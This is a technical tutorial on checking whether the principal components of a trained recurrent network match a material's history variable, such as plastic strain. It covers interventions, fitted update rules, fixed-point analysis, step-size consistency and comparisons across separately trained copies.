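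A score of 0 stands for the average, not for the absence of a quantity. If a component stores plastic strain, and plastic strain averages zero over the recording, holding the score at 0 should make the network treat the metal as fresh at every step. For the metal with a stiffness of 1 and a yield stress of 0.6, this gives a definite prediction on the loading path used earlier:

| Strain | Stress with memory intact | Stress with stored plastic strain held at zero |
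|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 |

The analyst should reset the score after the network produces its output and before the next step. Otherwise the change reaches the output layer directly, and the result mixes the network's use of its memory with its use of the current state.

If the network instead stored the previous strain and stress, and the component held the previous strain, resetting the component to zero would make the network calculate a plastic strain equal to minus the previous stress. For fresh metal held at a strain of 0.4, the predicted stress would then rise from 0.4 to the limit of 0.6, whereas with plastic strain held at zero it would stay at 0.4.

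If removing the matched component lowers accuracy, that alone is weak evidence that the network uses it, because almost any large disturbance to the state lowers accuracy. A useful control moves the state by the same distance in a random direction. Removing a randomly chosen direction disturbs the state too little to be a fair comparison, because the state usually varies little along it.

Removing a component can also have no effect even though the network normally uses it. Removal eliminates all exact linear copies within the recorded vector, because they share the same component, but a copy may survive in an unrecorded layer or in a nonlinear form. In an LSTM, if the analyst changes only the hidden state, the network rebuilds it from the unchanged cell state at the next step. An analyst who changes the cell state should recompute the hidden state from it to keep the two consistent.

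A component that explains little variance can be essential. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained a plain recurrent network of 512 units to move along a track and stop in a reward zone. A cue marked the zone on half the trials. On the rest, the network had to work out its position by adding up its speed, which varied from step to step. The sixth component explained only 4.1 per cent of the variance, but holding it at zero reduced performance without the cue by 93 per cent. Removing components this far down the list hardly changed how well the researchers could decode the position from the state, so an analyst who measured only the decoding would have judged the component unimportant.

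Hawes and Nolan checked that the altered state stayed in its usual region and single units stayed in their usual range. For comparison, they increased all the recurrent weights by 10 per cent, which pushed the state far outside that region and left only 12.8 per cent of the reward.

### Keeping only the first few components

If the first $k$ components hold everything the network needs, it should still work when the analyst removes the others at every step. This is a stricter test than fitting the output to the recorded scores, because small errors feed back into the state and can accumulate.

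In the track network, the number of components needed depended on what Hawes and Nolan asked of it:

| Components kept | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | The state still tracks position, but behaviour suffers |
| 15 | Over 99% of rewards at the speeds used in training |
| More than 35 | Over 99% of rewards at new speeds |

The third component mattered only when the speeds differed from those in training. A test on familiar sequences would have marked it as dispensable.

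Hawes and Nolan then asked whether a simple set of connections produces this simple activity. They split the recurrent weight matrix into modes using singular value decomposition, which can also be used to find the principal components of recorded states. The modes describe connections rather than activity. The first two modes closely matched the first two component directions, and five modes earned more than 75 per cent of the reward at the training speeds. But the network needed at least 224 modes to exceed 99 per cent. At half the usual speed, a version with 128 modes earned no reward without the cue.

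A further experiment shows why the weaker modes matter. The researchers changed the speed for a single step and watched the first two modes. The position they encoded overshot or undershot, and the full network corrected most of the error at the next step. When the researchers cut the network down to two modes just before the correction, the error remained. Accuracy therefore depends as much on the small signals that correct the estimate as on the large ones that carry it. The weaker modes also mattered in a network trained to navigate a two-dimensional maze. Its first two components held 66 per cent of the variance, and 64 modes were enough for full reward, but its routes stayed inefficient until the researchers restored more modes.

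These networks could not perform accurately with low-dimensional activity alone, even though the leading components guided their behaviour. The detailed results come from one representative network, but removing components had the same main effects across 92 networks with different designs and starting weights.

Transformers show the same dependence on test conditions. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types. They then kept only the leading dimensions of the vectors that the second layer uses to look up earlier brackets. Four dimensions were enough for the simplified model to make nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns seen in training. On new patterns, the original still made almost no mistakes, but the simplified model's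 predictions often differed from it.

The researchers suggest that the leading dimensions captured coarse features, such as whether a bracket sat at an odd or even depth, which were enough for familiar patterns but not for new ones. They had also computed the dimensions from training sequences, which lack the deeper nesting.

Simplification can also make a network look better than it is. In another version, Friedman and colleagues made the second layer look up only the bracket it weighted most heavily. This version did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting, so someone who studied it would have overestimated how well the original handles such nesting.

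For a network that models a metal, the analyst should therefore compare the reduced and full versions on larger strains, more load reversals and different step sizes. The analyst should check the reduced version's output against the full network's, not just against the correct stress, because a faithful reduction also reproduces the full network's mistakes.

### Shifting the state by a known amount

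Shifting the stored plastic strain tests whether the output changes by the right amount. On the path in the table above, the metal has a plastic strain of 0.4 and a stress of −0.4 when the strain returns to zero. Raising the stored plastic strain by 0.1 should change the stress to −0.5. If the compression continues, the original and shifted networks should both reach −0.6 by a strain of −0.2 and agree from then on, because yielding overwrites the old plastic strain.

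To find how far to move the state, the analyst regresses each unit on the plastic strain. Each slope is how much that unit changes on average when the plastic strain rises by 1, so multiplying the slopes by 0.1 gives the shift for an increase of 0.1. This shift need not point along a principal component. In the earlier example, two signals $a$ and $b$ entered the state 60 degrees apart. Moving the state by 1 along the first component raises both signals by 0.58, so either could be responsible for an effect on the output. Moving it along $(1, 0)$, the direction that the regression finds, changes only $a$.

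Lampinen, Chan and Hermann used shifts of this kind to confirm that their networks relied on both properties. A shift along the direction for one property reversed the network's answer about that property on every test item and left the other answer unchanged, except when the shift was extremely large. The hard property's low variance made it easier to disturb, so it needed much smaller shifts than the easy one, but it was no less important to the network.

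The time of measurement matters as much as the size of the shift. Schuessler and colleagues pushed their networks once, either along the output weights or along a leading component. In the network with large output weights, a push along those weights immediately shifted the output by about 80, but the output later recovered. A push of the same size along the first component had a smaller immediate effect but permanently shifted the phase of the rotation. The network therefore used its leading components to sustain the rotation, although they held almost none of the output.

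An analyst can also hold the scores at chosen values instead of adding a fixed amount. Hawes and Nolan held the first two scores at the values that normally correspond to a given place on the track. When they used values for a place just before or inside the reward zone, the network stopped all along the track. When they used values for places far from the zone, it never stopped, even when it received the cue that it had reached the zone. This is strong evidence that the network uses these scores, because the relation between scores and places, measured in normal runs, predicted its behaviour.

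### Swapping a value between two sequences

In a swap, the analyst copies a component's score from one sequence into another and lets the network continue. In the first metal example, at a strain of 0.4, a fresh piece carried a stress of 0.4 and a previously stretched piece carried none. If the component holds the plastic strain, then after the scores are swapped and the strain is kept at 0.4 for the next step, the network should predict no stress for the fresh piece and a stress of 0.4 for the stretched one.

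Both sequences use the same strain, so the swap does not carry over a difference in strain. The deep learning textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise advises comparing inputs that differ in a controlled way, because a swap can move correlated variables together. The two pieces in this example also differ in accumulated plastic strain, so the analyst needs further pairs that differ in only one of these quantities.

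Replacing a recurrent network's whole memory with the memory from another sequence gives an exact comparison, because the network must then continue just as it would have after that other sequence, given the same later inputs. If the two sequences differ only in plastic strain, replacing just the component that encodes it should have nearly the same effect.

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, used swaps to search for directions instead of testing directions they already had. They trained GRUs and LSTMs, mostly with 128 units, to read 1 to 20 symbols followed by a trigger, then produce the same number of response symbols. A simple program could solve the task by counting up before the trigger and down after it. It needs one variable for the count and one for the phase.

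Their method, distributed alignment search, learns a change of coordinates for the state. It replaces some of the new coordinates with those from another sequence, and adjusts the change of coordinates until the network behaves as the program would with the swapped count. The researchers then measured how often the network got every remaining symbol right on new swaps. One version of the search required the swapped directions to be perpendicular to the rest, as principal components are, while the other allowed any invertible linear map.

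| Network | Symbols before and after the trigger | Count transferred, perpendicular directions | Count transferred, any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Different | 95% | 99% |
| GRU | Same | 37% | 99% |
| LSTM | Different | 99% | 99% |
| LSTM | Same | 96% | 99% |

For a GRU with different symbols, the principal components supported the same conclusion as the swaps. The first two scores moved along a line while the network counted up, jumped sideways at the trigger, and returned along a parallel line.

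When both phases used the same symbol, the scores instead jumped back to the start of the parallel line after the trigger and moved in the same direction as before, at a speed that depended on the count. This suggested a different program, which tracks the fraction of the response already completed. When the researchers tested this hypothesis on the same network, swapping the program's progress variable along perpendicular directions worked in only 58 per cent of cases, so the hypothesis fitted the plot better than it fitted the swap results.

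The search swapped 16 or 64 directions at a time, so its figures provide little evidence about a single component. But it could have chosen any 16 or 64 principal components, since they are perpendicular directions. Given the 37 per cent, swapping such a set would probably also fail in the GRU with identical symbols.

The success of the linear maps is harder to interpret because they also transferred the variables of a program that keeps separate counts of the symbols before and after the trigger, with about 97 or 98 per cent accuracy in the same GRUs. The single count is the difference between those two counts, so a linear map can turn one description into the other. As with history variables, a successful swap therefore identifies the information the network uses but not a unique set of variables.

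A unit's correlation with the count did not reliably show whether the network used it. In an LSTM with 20 units, two units followed the count closely, but swapping both transferred the count in only 40 per cent of cases, and the errors showed no consistent pattern. In an LSTM of the same size, swapping along one direction found by the search worked in 83 per cent of cases.

### States that the network never visits

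An intervention can combine values that never occur together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose the states fill a disc of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from the state $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it lies $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre. With enough swaps, some points will fall outside nearly any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

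The problem is even clearer when the network stores one quantity along a curve. In the earlier example, the network visits the scores $(0, -1)$ and $(2, 1)$. Copying the first score from the second state into the first state gives $(2, -1)$. Both values occur normally, but the network never produces them together, so its response may reveal nothing about how it normally works.

Grant, Han and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it doesn't change any later computation that the analyst's claim is about. In a plain recurrent network, a change $\delta$ to the state is certainly harmless if $V\delta = 0$ and $W\delta = 0$, where $V$ holds the output weights and $W$ the recurrent weights. In a gated network, this guarantee requires the same condition for every gate. Departures are dangerous when the new state activates a pathway that the network does not normally use.

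*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for? (2023)* gives an example with three units. For an input $x$, the units hold $x$, 0 and $x$, and the output weights can be 0, 2 and 1, so the output is $x$ and comes entirely from the third unit. Now swap the state along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ with that of another input $x'$. The units become

$$\left(\frac{x+x'}{2},\ \frac{x'-x}{2},\ x\right)$$

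and the output becomes $x'$, just as if the analyst had swapped the third unit. The direction appears to carry the input to the output. In fact it combines a unit that the output ignores with one that is normally always 0.

A principal component with nonzero variance cannot cause this particular illusion on the recording that defines it. If the state never varies along a direction $d$, then $Cd = 0$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix, and

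$$v^\top d = \frac{v^\top C d}{\lambda} = 0$$

so the component is perpendicular to the unused direction. Directions found by maximising the effect of a swap have no such protection, and neither do the weights of a linear probe. This is an advantage of starting from principal components, although a nonlinear network can still respond abnormally to a combination of scores that it never visits.

Swapping the whole state is a good check because it leaves an unused unit at its normal value. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) makes this check on published results from a language model. Swapping along one misleading direction reduced the model's preference between two answers by 46.7 per cent, while swapping the whole layer scored −8 per cent on the same measure. An effect much larger than the effect of swapping the whole state is a warning sign, though Wu and colleagues argue that such effects can still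 be meaningful.

One can also measure how unusual the new state is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing language models, uses the Mahalanobis distance

$$D = \sqrt{(h'-\mu)^\top C^{-1} (h'-\mu)}$$

which measures distance from the average relative to the spread in each direction. By default it flags states with $D$ above 2. That threshold is too low for a state with many units. If the states follow a normal distribution, about 14 per cent of them exceed it in two dimensions, and nearly all do in 64, where the typical distance is 8. It is better to set the threshold from recorded states that were not used to estimate $\mu$ and $C$. The measure also fails on curved paths: it gives the impossible pair $(2, -1)$ exactly the same distance as the visited state $(2, 1)$. The distance to the nearest recorded state can tell them apart if the recording is dense enough.

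Smaller changes reduce the problem. Replacing a score with one from another sequence also helps, because it disturbs the distribution of states less than using the average, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of these methods. When directions come from a search, Grant, Han and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the altered states close to natural ones. In a large language model, this reduced departures from natural states without making the swaps less accurate.

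These precautions do not reveal causes that the analyst did not think to test. *Representation biases* points out that researchers usually choose what to change with the same methods that favour high-variance signals. A strong intervention on one component can also mask another's contribution, making the first look like the only cause. The analyst should therefore measure how much of the network's output the matched component leaves unexplained, and search the minor components for the rest.

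## Testing whether the component follows the known law

A network can store and use a component that resembles plastic strain on every test sequence, but update it by a rule that differs from the law of plasticity. The two rules may produce nearly the same curve on sequences similar to those used in training. To look for a difference, an analyst can fit the component's update rule, run the network under conditions absent from its training, and repeat both tests on separately trained copies.

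### Fitting the update rule

A component is more likely to match the shape of a curve by accident than the constants of an update rule. In the viscoelastic material of *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Mechanics*, the branch stress decays with a time constant of 0.25 while the stress is constant. After 0.1 time units, or 1,000 steps, it falls to $e^{-0.1/0.25}$, or 67 per cent, of its initial value. The material's other time constant, 0.1667, applies when the strain is constant, and would leave 55 per cent. Over a short hold, both curves look like slightly bent lines, but 67 and 55 per cent are easy to distinguish with a fit.

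The fit has to allow for the arbitrary scale and offset of a component score $z$. The analyst can collect pairs of readings that lie 1,000 steps apart within the same hold, and fit

$$z_{t+1000} = \rho\, z_t + \beta\,\sigma + c$$

where $\sigma$ is the stress during that hold. The time constant is then $-0.1/\ln\rho$. Changing the sign, scale or offset of the score leaves $\rho$ unchanged.

The coefficient $\beta$ distinguishes the branch stress from the strain, which look alike during a single hold. The branch stress has a $\beta$ of zero because it decays to zero at any constant stress, while the strain has a nonzero $\beta$ because it settles at a level proportional to the stress. Both have a $\rho$ of 0.67, as does any weighted sum of them that changes during the hold, so a clearly different $\rho$ would be evidence against all these candidates.

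Fitting the change over a single step would be much less reliable. Suppose the score also contains fluctuations that are uncorrelated between readings and have 5 per cent of the signal's variance. They reduce the fitted $\rho$ by a factor of 1.05, which lowers the estimated time constant from 0.25 to 0.22 if the fit is over 1,000 steps, but to about 0.002 if it is over one step.

The law also predicts that the branch stress decays with the time constant of 0.1667 when the material's strain is held constant. To test this, the analyst can feed the network the gradually falling stress that would keep the real material's strain constant. A component that forgets at the right rate under constant stress will pass this test only if it also responds to changes in stress with the right strength.

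For the simulated metal with a yield stress of 0.6 and a stiffness of 1, the whole update rule fits on one line:

$$\varepsilon^P_t = \min\!\big(\max(\varepsilon^P_{t-1},\ \varepsilon_t - 0.6),\ \varepsilon_t + 0.6\big)$$

The plastic strain stays constant unless it differs from the current strain by more than 0.6. After the metal yields in tension, the strain must fall by 1.2 before the plastic strain changes again, as on the earlier loading path. From then on, the two change by equal amounts. The analyst can measure this fall on the strain axis, whatever the scale of the score, and it should be 1.2 for both large and small cycles. A component that follows the accumulated plastic strain would also stay constant during this fall, but it would then move in the same direction as it did in tension instead of reversing.

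A single score need not have an update rule of its own, because its next value may depend on other components. The analyst can then fit the first $k$ scores together:

$$z_{t+1} = M z_t + B x_t + c$$

Here $z_t$ is a vector of scores, $x_t$ is the input and $M$ is a $k \times k$ matrix. For a linear law such as the viscoelastic one, the eigenvalues of $M$ should include the law's decay factor per step, which is 0.9996 in this dataset. If adding more scores keeps changing the eigenvalues with the slowest decay, the first $k$ scores do not form a self-contained memory. Longer intervals again make the estimate less sensitive to fluctuations.

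Finally, the fitted rule should run on its own through a new sequence, given only the first state and the inputs. Predicting one step ahead is a weak test because each value in nearly any smooth series is close to the one before it.

### Fixed points and linearisation

An analyst who has the network's weights can examine its update rule directly. A fixed point is a state that the network maps to itself when the input stays constant. Near such a point, the network behaves almost linearly:

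$$\Delta h_t \approx J\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J_{\text{in}}\,\Delta x_t$$

where $\Delta h$ and $\Delta x$ are small departures from the fixed point and its constant input. The matrices $J$ and $J_{\text{in}}$ contain the derivatives of the new state with respect to the old state and the input. (For an LSTM, the state here means the hidden and cell states together.) Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $J$ describes a mode that shrinks or grows by a factor of $|\lambda|$ per step, with a time constant of $|1/\ln|\lambda||$ steps.

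David Sussillo and Omri Barak showed in 2013 how to find fixed and slow points in trained networks by searching for states where the network barely moves. They tried the method on a network that stored three bits, one that generated sine waves and one that computed a moving average. They could infer each network's mechanism from these points and the linear behaviour around them.

The known law determines what this search should find in a network trained on a material. When the simple metal is held at a strain of $\varepsilon$, every plastic strain between $\varepsilon - 0.6$ and $\varepsilon + 0.6$ is possible and stays constant. The network should therefore have a line of fixed points, with an eigenvalue of 1 along it. At constant stress, the viscoelastic material has a single resting state, which it approaches with a time constant of 2,500 steps. Its network should therefore have one fixed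 point for each stress, with an eigenvalue of 0.9996.

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* applied the method to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. The natural candidate for the law is a running total, in which positive words add to the score, negative words subtract from it and neutral words leave it unchanged. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the researchers found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve aligned with the output weights, as a running total would require. Positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite directions along this curve, and neutral words had little effect.

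The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. Over an average review of about 175 words, the slowest mode keeps 84 per cent of its content and the next two keep 17 per cent each. The slowest mode therefore holds most of the memory of early words. The researchers found the same arrangement in nearly all combinations of four network designs and three datasets. One exception was a plain recurrent network trained on Yelp reviews, which had an unstable oscillation.

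The linear approximation predicted the LSTM's next state with an error of about 10 per cent, but the errors accumulated over many steps, and the linearised network classified reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3 per cent worse than the LSTM, so the drop in accuracy came from the approximation rather than from a need for a more complex rule.

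A running total ignores word order, so it cannot handle "not bad". The study's accuracy table suggests how much this matters. The three gated designs beat a simple model that ignores word order by 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points on Yelp reviews, but none of the networks beat it on IMDB film reviews. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examined how a GRU handles such modifiers, using an artificial task where "extremely" strengthened the sentiment of the next word and "not" reversed that of the next four. The GRU again had a line of slow points with one eigenvalue close to 1, but it also had faster modes linked to the short-lived effects of the two words. With more than two categories, the network has to keep more than one total. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes earlier work in which networks with $N$ categories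 stored their evidence in $N-1$ dimensions, for example in a triangle for three categories.

Two details matter when applying this method to a principal component. First, a principal component direction is usually not an eigenvector of $J$. If $\ell$ is a left eigenvector, meaning that $\ell^\top J = \lambda \ell^\top$, then

$$\ell^\top \Delta h_t \approx \lambda\,\ell^\top \Delta h_{t-1} + \ell^\top J_{\text{in}}\,\Delta x_t$$

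so the weighted sum $\ell^\top \Delta h$ has an update rule of its own. A principal component score has one only if its direction is also a left eigenvector. If the leading component fails the test, the law may still hold for a different weighted sum of the units.

Second, how slow a point must be depends on the length of the task. The sentiment study accepted a point if the mean squared change of its units was below $10^{-8}$ per step, or a typical change of less than 0.0001. Over 175 words, a steady drift at that limit adds up to less than 0.02. Over the 10,000 steps of the plasticity sequences, it could reach 1, which is half the range of a hidden unit. So a search for the metal's line of fixed points needs a much stricter threshold.

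### Leaving the training conditions

*Machine learning of evolving physics-based material models for multiscale solid mechanics* (Rocha, Kerfriden and van der Meer, 2023) shows how a network can fit its training data with the wrong rule. The researchers trained an LSTM with 5 units to predict the stress in a one-dimensional plastic material, using one path that only stretched the material and one that only compressed it. When they unloaded the material partway through a stretch, the network's predicted stress went back along the loading curve. A plastic material would have followed a different line and kept some permanent strain.

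The training data gave the network no reason to do more than copy the strain. When a path only stretches the simple metal, the plastic strain is $\varepsilon - 0.6$ from the moment of yielding, so a unit that copies the strain matches it perfectly from then on. The data are equally consistent with a material that has no memory and a curved elastic response. Principal component analysis on these paths could therefore show an excellent match with plastic strain, but a single unloading would reveal that the unit follows the total strain instead.

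Adding unloading to the training data helped only partly. Rocha and colleagues trained the network on two paths that unloaded at different strains, but it failed on a third that unloaded at a strain between them. They then took a path from the training data and held the strain at zero for five steps before loading began. This disturbed the predictions for much of the path. When they held the strain constant for five steps at the end, the predicted stress changed, although the stress in the material would have stayed the same.

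These networks learned from only a few paths, so their failures don't show what a network trained on thousands of paths would do. But more data of the same kind may leave the same gap. For example, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Mechanics* describes training its plastic network on ramps and doesn't mention holds. Holding the strain would therefore be a simple and informative test of that network's first component.

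If the component matches the known law under the training conditions but fails outside them, the network may still approximate the law over a limited range. The analyst can report that range, for instance as the strains and step sizes over which the distance of 1.2 holds.

### Stationarity and self-consistency

Guevara Garban and colleagues describe two requirements, which they attribute to Bonatti and Mohr. A network is stationary if its predicted stress and internal state stay constant while the strain is held fixed. It is self-consistent if its predictions do not change when a strain path is divided into finer steps. Both requirements apply to rate-independent materials, whose response does not depend on the speed of loading.

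The simple metal meets both requirements exactly. If the strain rises from 0 to 1.0 in one step, the update rule gives a plastic strain of 0.4. If it rises in ten steps instead, the plastic strain stays at zero until the strain reaches 0.6, then grows to the same 0.4.

A component score that depends on the number of steps therefore cannot be the history variable of such a material. Suppose the analyst feeds the same path to the network in 100 steps and in 1,000 steps, and the score ends at two different values. The plastic strain is the same at the end of both runs, so no fixed formula can convert it into the score. Another weighted sum of the state units may still end at the same value in both runs, so the analyst should check the fitted readout as well as the single component.

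Ordinary recurrent networks easily fail this test because their memory decays at every step, even when the strain is held constant. A unit that keeps 99 per cent of its value at each step retains 37 per cent after a hold of 100 steps and 13 per cent after 200. Its response to a reversal also depends on how fast the strain changes. If the unit averages the strain in this way, and the strain rises steadily and then falls at the same speed, the unit's value starts to fall only after the strain has dropped by a certain amount. That amount is about 0.07 when the strain changes by 0.001 per step and about 0.7 when it changes by 0.01. For the metal it is 1.2 at any speed.

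In *Learning the Constitutive Behavior of Materials via Neural Operators and Causal Attention*, Arora, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026) measured how the number of steps used to describe a path affects predictions. They trained a GRU with two layers of 100 units on plasticity paths of 50 steps. On 100 zigzag paths, also of 50 steps, its mean error was 0.32 per cent, the lowest of the six models they compared. On its own, this result would have made the GRU look like the best model of the material. But when they described the same paths in 1,000 steps, its error rose to 12.41 per cent.

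One can instead build the requirement into the update rule. The minimal state cell, as *Constitutive State-Space Modeling of Path-Dependent Plasticity* presents it, splits each strain increment into a size $\nu$ and a direction. It then updates its state $\chi$ by

$$\chi_t = g \odot \chi_{t-1} + (1-g)\odot\beta, \qquad g = e^{-\alpha\nu}$$

where a small network computes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the old state and the direction. If the strain does not change, $\nu$ is zero, $g$ is 1 and the state stays exactly the same. Dividing an increment into two halves gives the same total factor, since $e^{-\alpha\nu/2}\,e^{-\alpha\nu/2} = e^{-\alpha\nu}$. But the cell recomputes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ after the first half, so the agreement is only approximate and improves as the steps become smaller. This fits the results: the cells failed on coarser steps than those in training, as described earlier,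 but coped well with finer ones. A second design in the same paper, with a linear state update, kept its mean squared error near $10^{-6}$ for every combination of training and test step sizes.

Yatkın, Kõrgesaar and Kurban (2026) used a similar idea in *Embedding Consistent Recurrent Neural Networks in Finite Element Simulations* to predict when a metal sheet will start to fail. Their network moves its state towards a new candidate by an amount proportional to the size of the strain increment. On one path, it predicted failure after 66.0 per cent of the loading with 400 steps and 65.0 per cent with 100,000 or more. A plain recurrent network's predictions drifted as the number of steps grew. The two networks also received different inputs, as the researchers point out, so the update rule may not explain the whole difference.

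Self-consistency does not guarantee accuracy, because a state can depend only on the path and still follow the wrong law. Yatkın and colleagues also tested both networks on more complicated paths with 400 steps, the number used in training. The plain network had a mean squared error of 0.0017 on these paths, and the consistent network had an error of 0.0122.

A network can also pass these tests for reasons unrelated to its learned weights. Guevara Garban and colleagues trained their LSTM on paths with randomly varied numbers of steps, and added a rule that updates the stored state only after the strain has moved by a minimum distance. When they increased the number of steps from 101 to about 10 million, the error rose only from 1.68 to 1.95 per cent, and the average number of state updates levelled off at about 1,050. During a hold, the added rule returns the previous stress without running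 the network, so they note that stationarity comes from the rule and not from the trained weights. An analyst who wants to know what the weights learned should switch the rule off before recording the states. Every state variable of a minimal state cell also stays constant during a hold, whatever it stores, so its constancy is not evidence that it matches plastic strain.

The step-size test needs a change for viscoelastic materials, because their response depends on time. A network that receives only the stress at each step cannot distinguish coarser sampling from faster loading, although the correct answers differ. Unless the network also receives the length of each step, the analyst should keep the step length used in training and vary how long the stress is held constant.

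### Repeating the analysis over trained copies

A network that passes these tests may still be an exception, because training starts from random weights, and different starting weights may lead to a different rule.

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, studied this variation on a large scale. They combined four designs (plain, LSTM, GRU and a simpler gated network) with two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of the penalty on large weights. They trained each of the 96 combinations from 30 random starts, which gave 2,880 networks for each of three tasks:

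| Task | What the networks had in common | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| Remember three bits | Eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of bits | Geometry of the states |
| Produce a sine wave of a given frequency | One fixed point per frequency, with a mode that oscillates at about that frequency | Geometry; small differences in the mode's frequency |
| Add up one of two noisy inputs | An approximate line of fixed points | Geometry; one slow mode in plain networks, many in gated ones |

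The researchers compared the networks' geometry by keeping the leading principal components of each network and computing canonical correlations between pairs of networks. The networks fell into groups by design and activation function. Invertible linear maps among the retained components do not change canonical correlations, so these differences were not due only to a different choice of axes.

The fixed points and modes agreed better, partly because they are a coarser description. Replacing the state $h$ with $Ah$, for an invertible matrix $A$, changes the principal components but not the number of fixed points or the eigenvalues of $J$, which becomes $AJA^{-1}$. The comparison also favoured agreement in the three-bit task, because the researchers left out the networks with an unusual number of fixed points (fewer than 10 per cent).

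Comparing fitted constants across several trained copies is therefore better than overlaying their component scores. Two copies may have different first components and yet both decay with a time constant of 0.25. The number of slow modes is a less reliable sign of the law, because gated networks used many modes to hold a total that plain networks held in one.

Agreement between copies can also arise without learning. Maheswaranathan and colleagues fed the inputs of the third task to trained and untrained plain networks. In some cases, a trained network had a higher canonical correlation with an untrained one than with a trained network that used a different activation function.

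Some work from 2026 compares networks trained on materials. The two magnesium networks of Raj and colleagues, described earlier, learned history variables that a linear map could convert into each other. *Constitutive State-Space Modeling of Path-Dependent Plasticity* reports a search over 312 minimal state cells of different sizes. For three materials, the error fell sharply until the cell had about seven state variables, and for a fourth it kept falling until twelve. The reference models have the same numbers of state variables. But six of these are stress components, which the output layer computes as weighted sums of the state, so any accurate cell needs at least six. The search therefore gives independent evidence only for the one remaining variable in the first three materials and the six in the fourth, and it shows how many there are but not what they represent.

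Copies that perform similarly on familiar data may also differ on unfamiliar data. When Yatkın and colleagues tuned their consistent network, the version with the lowest validation error was less accurate at other numbers of steps than one trained with larger batches, which they chose instead. The tests of the update rule should therefore be run on every copy, not only the one with the lowest error.

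If the copies agree, the result is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. More copies give stronger evidence. If ten out of ten pass, the true pass rate could still be as low as 74 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With thirty out of thirty, that lower limit rises to 90 per cent.

Training more copies of a network cannot correct a fault in data they all share. If one trained thirty LSTMs on the two paths that Rocha and colleagues used first, all thirty might wrongly predict that the material unloads along the loading curve, because nothing in the data contradicts that rule. The copies should therefore also differ in their training data, for example in the shapes of the ramps, the number of reversals, the step sizes and the presence of holds.

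A still stronger test is to change the material and train new copies of the network. Halving the metal's yield stress to 0.3 should reduce the distance the strain must travel after a reversal from 1.2 to 0.6. Doubling both time constants of the viscoelastic material should make the component keep 82 per cent of its deviation after 0.1 time units at constant stress, instead of 67 per cent. A regularity in the loading paths could produce the same component in every copy, but it would not make the fitted constants change with the material as predicted.
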